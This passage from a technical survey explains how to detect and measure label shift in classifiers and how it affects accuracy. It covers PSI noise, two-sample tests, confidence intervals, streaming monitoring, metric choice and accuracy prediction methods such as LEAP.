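When two distributions are close, the KL divergence between them depends on the squared differences in their class probabilities. According to *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018), if a large sample has m items and k classes, 2m times the KL divergence between the sample and its source follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The average KL divergence is therefore about (k − 1)/(2m). The PSI adds the KL divergences in both directions, so its average is about (k − 1)/m. With 100 classes and 1,000 test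 items, the average PSI is about 0.1 even without any shift, which reaches the conventional threshold for a small change. A fixed PSI threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the number of classes.

So far we have treated the source predictions as exact. If they come from n held-out items, 1/m in the formula for total variation becomes 1/m + 1/n. With 10,000 test items but only 500 source items, the floor in the running example is 0.017 instead of 0.0038. Comparing with the training prior avoids this noise but brings back the classifier's bias, which was 0.0125 in this example. This bias is more than three times the 0.0038 floor, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

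Correcting the predictions by inverting an exactly known confusion matrix also increases sampling noise. The average total variation without a shift rises by about 65%, to 0.62/√m, but the measured shift grows by only 50%, from 0.2675 to 0.40. Correction improves the estimate of a shift's size but doesn't make the shift easier to detect.

### Testing for a shift

Raw predictions are enough to test for a change in class frequencies because, under label shift and with an invertible confusion matrix, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class frequencies change. Lipton and colleagues therefore test the predictions instead of the unavailable labels, which can be done with any standard two-sample test. They call this method black box shift detection.

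For hard counts, a natural choice is the chi-squared test. With an exact source distribution, its statistic is

m Σᵢ (oᵢ − rᵢ)²/rᵢ,

where oᵢ is the observed share of test items predicted as class i. With three classes and no shift, the statistic exceeds 6.0 about one time in twenty. A test sample of 100 items that matched the predicted distribution in the running example would give 63.

Lipton and colleagues tested their method on MNIST's handwritten digits. They split the training images into three sets of 20,000, trained a small neural network on one of them for five epochs (passes through the data), and removed a fraction of the fives to create a label shift. They then compared the network's predictions on the other two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they removed no fives, the p-values were uniformly distributed,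 so the false alarm rate matched the significance level they chose.

When half of the fives were removed, the test on predictions detected the shift more often than a kernel two-sample test on the images themselves. This shift is small, and its total variation would be just under 0.05 if the digits were equally common. The test on predictions did nearly as well as an ideal test with access to the true labels. It detected shifts much less often with a network trained for one epoch than with one trained for five. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix also rose with training, and it can be calculated before any test data arrive.

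Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran a much broader comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reduced the dimensionality of the images with methods including principal components, random projections, autoencoders and a classifier's outputs, then applied two-sample tests to samples of 10 to 10,000 items. They also trained domain classifiers to tell source images from test images. The shifts they tested included removing items from a class, adding noise and making adversarial changes to the images. Testing the outputs of a classifier trained on the class labels worked best overall, even when the label shift assumption was false.

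That makes the test a good general alarm but poor evidence of label shift in particular.

Later work focuses more on whether a detected shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues had already suggested labelling the items that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the test data, and checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly for a rise in the error rate. They argue that raising an alarm for every shift is impractical, because many shifts are harmless and unnecessary alarms waste resources.

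### Significance is not severity

A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the size of the sample. In the running example, a shift of 0.40 gives a chi-squared statistic of about 63 with 100 test items. If the true frequencies were (0.81, 0.145, 0.045), the shift would be only 0.01, but about 182,000 items would give the same statistic. A busy website could collect that many items in a day, so it could find a highly significant shift every day even if the shift were only 0.01.

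A non-significant result does not prove that the label proportions are unchanged. With 100 items, a shift of 0.05 will usually go undetected.

An interval is more useful than a p-value for judging severity, but a test still helps in deciding whether to correct. Lipton and colleagues point out that correction can damage a classifier when no shift has occurred, so they suggest correcting only after a test has found a likely shift. This fits the earlier results on mild shifts, where the noise from correction sometimes outweighed the bias it removed.

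### Intervals for the test class frequencies

In the running example, only class 1's share falls, so the corrected total variation is 0.80 minus the estimate of q₁. With 1,000 test items and an exactly known confusion matrix, an approximate 95% interval for the severity is 0.40 ± 0.05. If the matrix is estimated from 1,000 source items, the interval widens to 0.40 ± 0.08. Only about 50 of those source items belong to class 3, and uncertainty about how the classifier labels that class accounts for more than half of the total variance.

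Ignoring this source of error can make an interval badly misleading. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated a two-class problem in which each class's scores follow a bell curve. The training share of positives was 33%, the test share was 20%, and there were 500 test items. The table gives the range over five estimators for intervals with a nominal coverage of 90%, meaning that 90% of them should contain the true share:

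| Treatment of the training data | Coverage | Average length (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution known exactly | 86–92% | 7.3–8.5 |
| 100 training items, their error ignored | 64–75% | 7.2–8.5 |
| 100 training items, bootstrap | 91–95% | 12.1–17.0 |

Each coverage figure comes from 100 simulated datasets, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the drop in the middle row is much too large for that.

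The bootstrap repeats the whole estimate on resampled data. Tasche resampled the training positives, training negatives and test items, each with replacement, and re-estimated the share of positives. After 999 repetitions, the middle 90% of the estimates formed the interval for that share.

Resampling only helps if the underlying estimator is right. Tasche also tested "error adjusted bootstrapping", a method that Daughton and Paul had proposed for social media data. The method worked when the share of positives fell from 33% to 20%, but when the share fell from 67% to 20%, only 14% to 22% of the intervals contained the true share in the sample. The estimates averaged 38% to 39% in that case, so they were still biased towards the training share.

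A better classifier shortens the intervals. Tasche compared a strong score, which ranks a random positive above a random negative 96% of the time, with a weak one that does so 76% of the time. With 500 test items and a known training distribution, adjusted count gave intervals averaging 8.5 percentage points for the strong score and 19.1 for the weak one. Maximum likelihood, which the EM algorithm computes, gave averages of 7.4 and 15.1. With 50 test items, 100 training items and a true share of 5%, adjusted count with the weak score gave intervals averaging 52 points, which is too long to be of much use.

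The correction can remove the bias of a weak classifier, but the estimate will still be noisy. This qualifies Forman's argument that good quantification methods make it possible to use much less accurate classifiers.

A safer way to get an interval for severity is to find the smallest and largest distances from p within the interval or region for q. If the region contains p, the smallest distance is zero. Bootstrapping the distance itself doesn't work well near zero, because nearly every resample gives a positive distance, so the resulting interval would exclude zero even without a shift.

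### Regions for the importance weights

With more than two classes, the uncertainties in the weights are linked, since a higher weight for one class has to come with lower weights elsewhere. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct a joint region for all the weights that is valid for finite samples. They first compute a confidence interval for every entry of the joint confusion matrix J and every predicted share in the test data. Write J⁻ and J⁺ for the matrices of lower and upper limits, and b⁻ and b⁺ for the limits on the predicted shares. The region contains every set of non-negative weights w that satisfies

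J⁺w ≥ b⁻ and J⁻w ≤ b⁺.

The region consists of the weights that could have produced the observed predictions with some matrix inside the limits. If the separate intervals have a combined error probability of at most δ, the region contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the lowest and highest possible weight for each class. If we treat p as known, it can also find the smallest total variation in the region, which gives a lower confidence limit on severity.

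An earlier method by Si and colleagues solves the equations step by step, using intervals instead of numbers. It can use the upper limit of a matrix entry at one step and the lower limit at another, although the entry has only one true value. In a two-class example from Li and colleagues, the method gives a lower limit of 0.111 for one weight, while the constraints give 0.118.

The difference is small with two classes but grows with more. In simulations, the older method's intervals were typically about 1.2 times as long as the new ones with two classes and about 1,900 times as long with 200 or more. The larger ratio mostly reflects how poor the older intervals were. The new region is still conservative, because it has to allow for an error in any of k² + k intervals. The new method took 1.7 seconds for 500 classes.

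Li and colleagues also measured coverage, but for prediction sets rather than for the weights. A prediction set is a list of labels that should include the right one, here 90% of the time. In a simulation with five classes and a pure label shift, sets based on the new region included the right label 93.6% of the time with the smallest samples and 90.5% with the largest. When they also increased the variance within each class by 20%, which violates the label shift assumption, coverage fell from 91.3% with 50 items to 87.5% with 100,000. With small samples, the region was wide enough to keep coverage above 90% despite the violation, but with more data it shrank around the wrong weights.

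### Data that arrive as a stream

Many classifiers run continuously, and the class mix can change as data come in. Lipton and colleagues note that an estimate from a longer window of recent items has less noise but partly reflects an outdated class mix.

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day and the class mix moves steadily by a total variation of 0.01 per day. A window of W patients is on average W/2 patients old, so its estimate lags by about 0.00005W. If we use the corrected noise floor from the running example, 0.62/√W, the two errors are:

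| Window | Noise | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (100 patients) | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| 3.4 days (340 patients) | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| 30 days (3,000 patients) | 0.011 | 0.150 |

The sum is smallest with a window of about 340 patients. If the mix changed ten times more slowly, the best window would be 4.6 times as long. Nobody knows in advance how fast the mix will change, and an epidemic can start suddenly after months of stability.

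Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the clinic runs a separate 5% test on each day's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Retesting all the data so far after each new patient also raises the risk. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary confidence limit with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once, at a time fixed in advance, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks fixes this but makes real shifts harder to detect.

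Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every time point simultaneously. Their test raises an alarm when the lower limit on the current error rate exceeds the upper limit on the source error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. The test needs some true labels, which may arrive late. Without labels, confidence sequences can track the share of items predicted as each class, but they will then detect any change in the predictions, harmful or not.

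Some online methods skip the test and let the estimated shift control how fast the model adapts. Park, Joe and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, measure the cosine distance between the model's current and previous outputs, which is 0 when they are proportional and 1 when they have no class in common. They use it to set the learning rate, the size of each update to the model:

learning rate = minimum + distance × (maximum − minimum).

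The update estimates the current class mix with BBSE, then weights each class's training loss accordingly. The method stores only the previous output and needs no labels.

Park and colleagues tested it on four image datasets with gradual, periodic and abrupt shifts from equal class frequencies towards a single class. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10, gradual | CIFAR-10, random jumps | Tiny ImageNet, gradual | Tiny ImageNet, random jumps |
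|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over full history | 66.4% | 19.5% | 69.0% | 42.7% |
| Average over recent window | 66.4% | 22.3% | 23.6% | 53.6% |
| Several learning rates in parallel | 60.7% | 59.7% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| ASAP | 77.4% | 76.5% | 72.4% | 72.5% |

ASAP had the highest accuracy for every dataset and type of shift, but it is less clear that measuring the shift is the reason. If the running example's predicted mix changed from its source value to its test value in one step, the cosine distance between the two would be only 0.07, even though the true total variation is 0.40. The learning rate would therefore move 7% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. A gradual shift would produce even smaller distances at each step, and with small batches much of the distance would be sampling noise. ASAP's accuracy also hardly varied with the type of shift, and raising the maximum learning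 rate a hundredfold from its best value lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Part of its advantage may come from small updates that do little damage to the original model. Including an unadapted model in the accuracy comparison would have helped to settle this, but Park and colleagues did not do so.

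## How much accuracy does a label shift cost when classes are imbalanced?

The three-class classifier labels 89% of source items correctly, but only 74% of test items after a label shift with a total variation distance of 0.40. The size of this drop depends on the severity of the shift, which classes became more common, and how well the classifier recognises them.

### The accuracy identity

Accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by how common each class is. Label shift changes the class frequencies but not the recalls, so

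test accuracy − source accuracy = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × recallᵢ.

The recalls in the running example are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50, so the change in accuracy is −0.40 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = −0.15.

The identity leads to a simple bound. The shrinking classes lose a total share equal to the total variation, and the growing classes gain the same share. The change in accuracy is therefore the total variation times the difference between the average recall of the growing classes and that of the shrinking ones. These averages are 0.575 and 0.95 here, and 0.40 × (0.575 − 0.95) is again −0.15. Neither average can lie outside the range of the recalls, so

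|change in accuracy| ≤ TV(p, q) × (highest recall − lowest recall).

In the running example, the upper bound on the fall in accuracy is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Accuracy would have fallen by that much if class 3 had gained the whole share that class 1 lost. With two classes, the bound is exact.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a looser bound, which multiplies twice the total variation by the highest error rate of any class and gives 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 here. The bound also has a second term for changes in the confusion matrix, so it still holds when the label shift assumption fails.

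A classifier's error rate is also at least the total variation distance between its predicted class distribution and the true one. In the running example, the true distribution moves by 0.40 between the source and test data, but the predicted one moves by only 0.2675. The error rates on the two datasets must therefore sum to at least the difference, 0.1325, so at least one of them must be 6.6% or more. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) prove this lower limit for two classes in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*. The limit is weak here, since the actual error rates are 11% and 26%.

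### Shifts that raise accuracy

If the test mix were (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) instead, the severity would be 0.15 and accuracy would rise from 0.89 to about 0.94, because the class that grew has the highest recall. A shift of the same severity from class 1 to class 3 would lower accuracy to about 0.82. Severity has no sign, so it gives little information about accuracy unless the recalls are reported with it.

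The most common class usually has the highest recall, but not always. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Nimble-9B, a language model tuned to choose between given options. On sentences from financial news, its recall was 0.96 for positive sentences and 0.95 for negative ones, but only 0.36 for neutral ones. It labelled about half of the neutral sentences as positive. Neutral sentences made up about 60% of the data, so these recalls imply an accuracy of about 60%. If all three classes were equally common, accuracy would rise to about 76%.

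### Why imbalanced training widens the recall gap

A classifier trained for accuracy assigns uncertain items to the common class because that guess is right more often. This raises recall on the common class and lowers it on the rare class.

In a simple example, two classes have normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for the common class and 2 for the rare one. The most accurate classifier assigns an item to the rare class if its input exceeds a threshold of 1 + ½ ln(common share / rare share).

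| Training mix | Threshold | Recall, common class | Recall, rare class | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| 90/10 | 2.10 | 98.2% | 46.1% | 52 |
| 99/1 | 3.30 | 99.95% | 9.7% | 90 |

The classes overlap equally in all three rows, so the training mix alone produces the gap. In practice, a model also has fewer examples of the rare class to learn from, which can widen the gap.

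Imbalance matters much less when the classes are easy to separate. If the centres were 4 apart instead of 2, training at 90/10 would produce a gap of only 7 points between the two classes' accuracies. A shift to 50/50 would then lower accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 20.9 points with centres 2 apart.

### Regainable and intrinsic loss

The classifier trained on a 90/10 class mix is 93.0% accurate on that mix and 72.1% accurate on a 50/50 mix. Some of this loss comes from a threshold that no longer suits the data. Correcting the probabilities for the new class frequencies, as described earlier, moves the threshold back to 1 and raises accuracy to 84.1%.

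Prior correction regains 12.0 of the 20.9 points lost. The other 8.9 points cannot be recovered, because even the best classifier does worse on a 50/50 mix, where always favouring one class no longer helps.

The split varies with the direction of the shift:

| Share of the originally rare class in the test data | Severity | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 97.7% | 99.0% |
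| 10% (no shift) | 0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 72.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 51.3% | 93.0% |

In the last row, the class proportions are swapped. The task is as easy as before, so correction recovers all 41.7 points of lost accuracy. In the first row, accuracy rises without correction, but it could have risen further.

Accuracy can also stay the same under label shift even when correcting for the shift would improve it. A classifier trained at 50/50 has the same recall for both classes, so its accuracy is 84.1% on every test mix. On a 90/10 mix, correction would raise it to 93.0%.

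The correction doesn't need a very precise estimate of q. On the 50/50 test data, the uncorrected classifier assigns only 24% of items to the rare class. Correcting with this raw hard count instead of the true 50% would still achieve about two thirds of the possible gain, raising accuracy to 80.3%. With an estimate of 45%, accuracy would be only 0.1 points lower than with the true value, because accuracy changes little near the best threshold. This helps explain why better estimators of q improved accuracy so little in Hu and Barria's experiments.

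The accuracy regained through correction also depends on how detailed the classifier's probabilities are. In the worked example of EM, the three-class classifier could output only three sets of probabilities. Applying the true weights of 0.5, 2 and 6 changes the probabilities in each set but not the most likely class, so accuracy stays at 74%. With finer-grained probabilities, correction would probably change the predicted class of some uncertain items.

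Tian, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, prove that no classifier is more accurate than the corrected one if the original probabilities are exactly right. In practice the probabilities are not exactly right, and full correction can then assign too many items to rare classes. Tian and colleagues therefore raise each importance weight to a power λ, chosen on validation data, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. With the exact probabilities of the two bell curves, λ = 0.5 would give an accuracy of 80.7% on the 50/50 mix, so partial correction still recovers most of the accuracy that full correction would recover.

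### Evidence from medical images

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effects of growing label shifts on 30 medical image tasks, 24 of which had two classes. The images included X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy frames. The researchers trained a neural network for each task and set aside a development test set with balanced classes. They drew deployment test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. For two classes, a ratio of 10 is a 91% to 9% split, a total variation distance of 0.41 from the balanced set.

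Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, and temperature scaling didn't fix it. Godau and colleagues also tried bias-corrected temperature scaling, with each calibration item weighted by its class's importance weight. This kept the classwise calibration error close to zero up to an imbalance ratio of 10, even when the prevalences they used were slightly wrong.

Of the decision rules compared on the two-class tasks, choosing the most probable class after the weighted recalibration gave the best accuracy at every ratio. The average error was 25% lower than without recalibration. Some of this reduction probably came from correcting ordinary overconfidence, so it doesn't measure only the accuracy that prior correction recovers. A threshold tuned on the balanced development set did not carry over to the shifted data.

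Finally, they compared each metric's value on the development and deployment sets. These were the largest absolute differences:

| Metric | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 score | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Accuracy may have been higher on the deployment data, so the differences are not necessarily losses. The difference of 0.41 is likely a gain. A classifier that labelled every image as the common class would be right 91% of the time at a ratio of 10 and 50% of the time on the balanced set, a difference of 0.41. Recalibrating a weak classifier for a rare class could easily make it label images this way. Without recalibration, a difference of 0.18 on a two-class task would require recall to differ by about 0.44 between the classes.

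Godau and colleagues recommend reporting expected cost, which weights each type of error by its cost and by the estimated deployment prevalence of the true class. If all errors cost the same, expected cost is one minus the accuracy that the identity gives. They found expected cost reliable at every ratio, even when the estimated prevalences were slightly wrong. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) later added a step that estimates the prevalences from data, and reported that the estimates were accurate on the 30 tasks.

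Few researchers seem to take such precautions. Of 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used these datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

### Evidence from synthetic images

In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that label shift had almost no effect on accuracy. They trained a generative model for each of three classes of animal faces (cats, dogs and wild animals) and used these models to produce labelled images. Each class's images always came from the same model, so changing the class mix produced a pure label shift.

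They trained classifiers on sets of 5,000 images with increasingly unequal classes, and tested all of them on the same 2,000 images with balanced classes. The validation images came from each classifier's own training mix. All figures are averages over three runs:

| Training mix | KL(p‖q), nats | Total variation | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0 | about 0 | 98.2% | 97.7% |
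| 40/35/25 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 50/30/20 | 0.070 | 0.17 | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| 60/25/15 | 0.158 | 0.27 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 70/20/10 | 0.293 | 0.37 | 98.8% | 97.4% |

Test accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points from the first row to the last, but each row is a different classifier tested on the same data. The identity applies to one classifier on two class mixes, so we need to compare validation and test accuracy within a row. The classifier trained at 70/20/10 lost 1.4 points between validation and test. The classifier trained on equal classes lost 0.5 points without any shift, so about 0.9 of the 1.4 points may be due to label shift.

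This is still a small loss. The largest shifts in the two studies were about equally severe, with a total variation of 0.37 here and 0.41 for the two-class medical tasks, but the recalls here are closer together. The animal faces are so easy to tell apart that the best possible accuracy is 99.8%. The last classifier's average error over the three classes is 2.6%, so no class can have an error above 7.9%. The recall gap is therefore at most 7.9 points, and the bound limits the loss to 0.37 × 7.9, or 2.9 points. The medical figures are also the largest differences found in 30 tasks, which exaggerates the contrast.

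Khorasani and colleagues also added noise to the training images, and the strongest noise lowered accuracy on clean test images to 77%. They conclude that, at comparable KL divergences, the type of shift matters far more than its size. But the KL divergence in their detailed results compares only class frequencies, so it is about 0.0001 for the noisy sets. The results show that noise can be much more harmful than imbalance, but not that the two shifts were equally large.

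### Averages over many shifts

Iqbal and colleagues also found small effects for text classifiers that pass uncertain items to a human. They set a confidence threshold that accepted about 80% of items, then measured the error rate among accepted items on 200 shifted test sets per dataset. For DeBERTa, a language model trained on each task, the average error rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on any of five datasets. For Jev, a commercial model used without task-specific training, the average rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on a set of questions.

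Individual changes could be much larger than these averages. The random class mixes were centred on the training mix, so each class's share stayed the same on average. By the identity, the average change in overall accuracy is therefore zero, however wide the recall gap. The error rate among accepted items doesn't follow the identity exactly, but most of its increases and decreases should also cancel. A team that faces one particular shift needs to know the change for that shift.

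### The choice of metric

The same shift can lower one metric and raise another. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls, so label shift leaves it unchanged. Precision is the share of items assigned to a class that really belong to it, and depends strongly on how common the class is. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes. The running example gives:

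| Metric | Training mix | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Precision of class 3 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The first shift lowers accuracy by 15 points but barely affects macro-F1. The second raises accuracy but lowers macro-F1 by 11 points, mainly because most of the items now assigned to class 3 belong to other classes.

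With two classes, precision can fall sharply even if accuracy stays the same. A test that correctly identifies 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people has an accuracy of 90% at any prevalence. Its precision is also 90% when half of the patients are sick, but only 8% when 1% are. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of models for detecting high blood pressure in the lungs, calls this the "prevalence trap". Researchers often develop these models on artificially balanced data, whereas fewer than 1% of people in a screening programme may have the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, a test with 90% specificity gives about ten false positives for each true positive, even if it finds every case.

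A falling F1 score is weak evidence that a model has become worse at telling the classes apart, because F1 can fall when only prevalence changes. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026), models that mark defects in images of potatoes lost up to 20% of their F1 score when defect prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, and up to 52% when it fell from 100% to 5%. The medical test above would lose 47% of its F1 score if prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, although its accuracy and recalls would not change.

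Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use this distinction to monitor classifiers over time. With two classes, they track recall and specificity. With more, they track the rows of the confusion matrix, which give the prediction rates for each true class. Specificity is not enough with more than two classes because it pools all the other classes, and their proportions can change. In the running example, the specificity for class 2 falls from 0.95 to 0.89 under the first shift, although every prediction rate stays the same. In their experiments, a detector based on the prediction rates raised no excess false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors based on the overall error rate. The prediction-rate detector needs true labels, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test does.

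Prior correction can improve one metric while worsening another. If we correct the bell-curve classifier trained at 50/50 for a 90/10 mix, its accuracy rises from 84.1% to 93.0%, but its balanced accuracy falls from 84.1% to 72.1%. Zhang and colleagues also found that, under strong shifts, adapting their classifiers raised accuracy and average precision but lowered average recall by a significant margin. They take this as a sign that current adaptation methods are not consistently effective. But a correct adaptation should produce some of this fall, because it is meant to improve accuracy on the actual test mix. If all classes matter equally, the probabilities should be corrected to equal class frequencies instead, whatever the test mix. Tian and colleagues prove that metrics averaged over classes implicitly assume equal class frequencies.

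### Evaluating a model over a range of prevalences

A hospital often doesn't know the prevalence it will face, but can give a plausible range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging a model's performance over that range. Clinical experts choose the limits of the range, and the method gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the prevalence. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight goes to prevalences below 1 in 1,000. At each prevalence, the method corrects the model's probabilities for the new class mix and applies a decision threshold that reflects the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms. The average has a closed form, which is a version of log loss with the probabilities clipped to the relevant range.

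The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also stays the same under label shift. It is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Flores and colleagues show that for a calibrated model, AUC corresponds to averaging accuracy over a range of prevalences. But the model's scores determine how much weight each prevalence gets, so the AUCs of two models can reflect different ranges. AUC also does not measure calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores.

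For a classifier that won't be corrected after deployment, it is simpler to calculate accuracy at the two ends of the prevalence range. Accuracy changes linearly with prevalence, so its lowest and highest values are at those ends. For example, the bell-curve classifier trained at 90/10 is 97.7% accurate when the rare class makes up 1% of the data and 72.1% accurate when it makes up 50%.

Flores and colleagues applied their method to predictions of death in intensive care. Overall accuracy was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but only because the two groups had different death rates. When the groups were compared at the same death rate, accuracy was lower for African American patients at every rate. The AUC was also higher for African American patients, but the predictions for them were badly calibrated. The public dataset contains too few African American patients,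 and too few deaths among them, to establish whether these differences hold more widely.

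## Can accuracy be predicted directly from the unlabelled predictions?

Recalls stay the same under label shift, so we can predict a classifier's accuracy without test labels. We estimate q from the predictions and weight the source recalls by it. In the running example, a correct estimate of q gives the true accuracy of 0.74. Using the hard count instead gives 0.80, because the hard count understates the shift. Using the source accuracy, and so ignoring the shift, gives 0.89.

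The predicted accuracy can still be close if the estimate of q is slightly wrong. By the earlier bound on changes in accuracy, an error of 0.05 in total variation would shift the prediction by at most about two percentage points.

### LEAP

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, predict the whole confusion table for the test data. Each cell is the share of test items with a given true class and a given prediction, so n classes give n² unknowns. The diagonal adds up to accuracy, and the same table also gives precision, F1 and other metrics. Under label shift, the cells have to satisfy four sets of linear equations:

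- All the cells add up to 1.
- The cells for each predicted class add up to the share of test items that received that label, which we can observe.
- Within each true class, the cells have the same proportions as on source data.
- The cells for each true class add up to its estimated test frequency.

The pneumonia detector is a simple two-class case. In January it flagged 5% of patients, and its recall of 70% and false positive rate of 0.03% implied that 7.1% were ill. It must therefore have flagged 70% of that 7.1%, or 4.97% of all patients, correctly. The row and column totals give the rest:

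| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.97% | 0.03% | 5.00% |
| Not flagged | 2.13% | 92.87% | 95.00% |
| Total | 7.10% | 92.90% | 100% |

The predicted accuracy is 97.8%, down from 99.9% in August. F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.82, because false alarms are now rare compared with real cases. With two classes, accuracy also has a closed form:

accuracy = 1 + q × (2 × recall − 1) − share flagged.

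There are (n + 1)² equations for n² unknowns, which here means nine equations for four cells. If q comes from inverting the confusion matrix, all nine are consistent and the extra ones are redundant. If q comes from another estimator, they can conflict. For example, if that estimator put the true rate at 8%, the detector should have correctly flagged 5.6% of patients, but it flagged only 5% in total. The closed form would then give an impossible false positive share of −0.6%.

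The versions of LEAP handle such conflicts differently. The simplest, S-LEAP, multiplies each cell of the source table by the importance weight of its true class and uses the observed predictions only to estimate q. O-LEAP finds the valid table that comes closest to satisfying all the equations.

Volpi and colleagues mainly estimate q with KDEy. This method estimates a smooth density of predicted probabilities for each class, then finds the mix of these densities that best fits the test data. The probabilities come from a second classifier trained on the validation data, not from the classifier under evaluation.

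### How accurate the predictions are

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, in *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*, tested an earlier version of LEAP on 29 two-class datasets. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 test samples of 100 items, with the share of positives chosen at random between 0 and 100%. The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, and includes two methods based on the classifier's confidence, explained below.

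| Classifier | Source accuracy | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidence | LEAP, matrix inversion | LEAP, KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Support vector machine | 17.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Neural network | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

LEAP with KDEy had the lowest average error for every type of classifier, but its lead over difference of confidence was small. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because accuracy varies by chance. If both recalls are 80%, the accuracy on 100 items will differ from 80% by about three points on average.

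The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a dataset where only 2.1% of the training items were positive, the source accuracy of logistic regression was off by 37 points on average, while LEAP was off by 7. But for a support vector machine on a dataset of white wines, LEAP was off by 37 points and source accuracy by 28. Every method also tended to do worse on less accurate classifiers, which are the ones users most need to be warned about.

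The 2025 experiments added 24 datasets with more than two classes, and O-LEAP had the lowest errors overall on both groups. This improves on the earlier paper, whose preliminary tests on 21 multiclass datasets found no significant difference between any of the methods and plain source accuracy. O-LEAP did much worse when hard counts replaced KDEy as the quantifier, while giving it the true q improved it only slightly.

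How well each method worked also depended on the severity of the shift. When there was almost no shift, source accuracy often gave the best prediction, just as the uncorrected hard count sometimes gave the best estimate of q. On two-class data, the errors of LEAP and difference of confidence stayed fairly stable as the shift grew, but the errors of average thresholded confidence increased. With more classes, every method got worse under large shifts.

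Predicted accuracy can also help choose between classifiers. A label shift changes accuracy by different amounts for classifiers with different recalls, so the best one on source data may not be the best on test data. In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani train many versions of a classifier, some with different class weights, and use O-LEAP to pick one for each new batch of unlabelled data. They report that this gives much higher accuracy than picking a single version on source data.

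### Intervals for predicted accuracy

A predicted accuracy is hard to use without a measure of its uncertainty. In the running example, with 1,000 test items and an exactly known confusion matrix, the prediction has an approximate 95% interval of 74% ± 2 points. If the matrix is estimated from 1,000 source items, the interval widens to ± 8 points, and about four fifths of the variance comes from the few class 3 items in that source sample.

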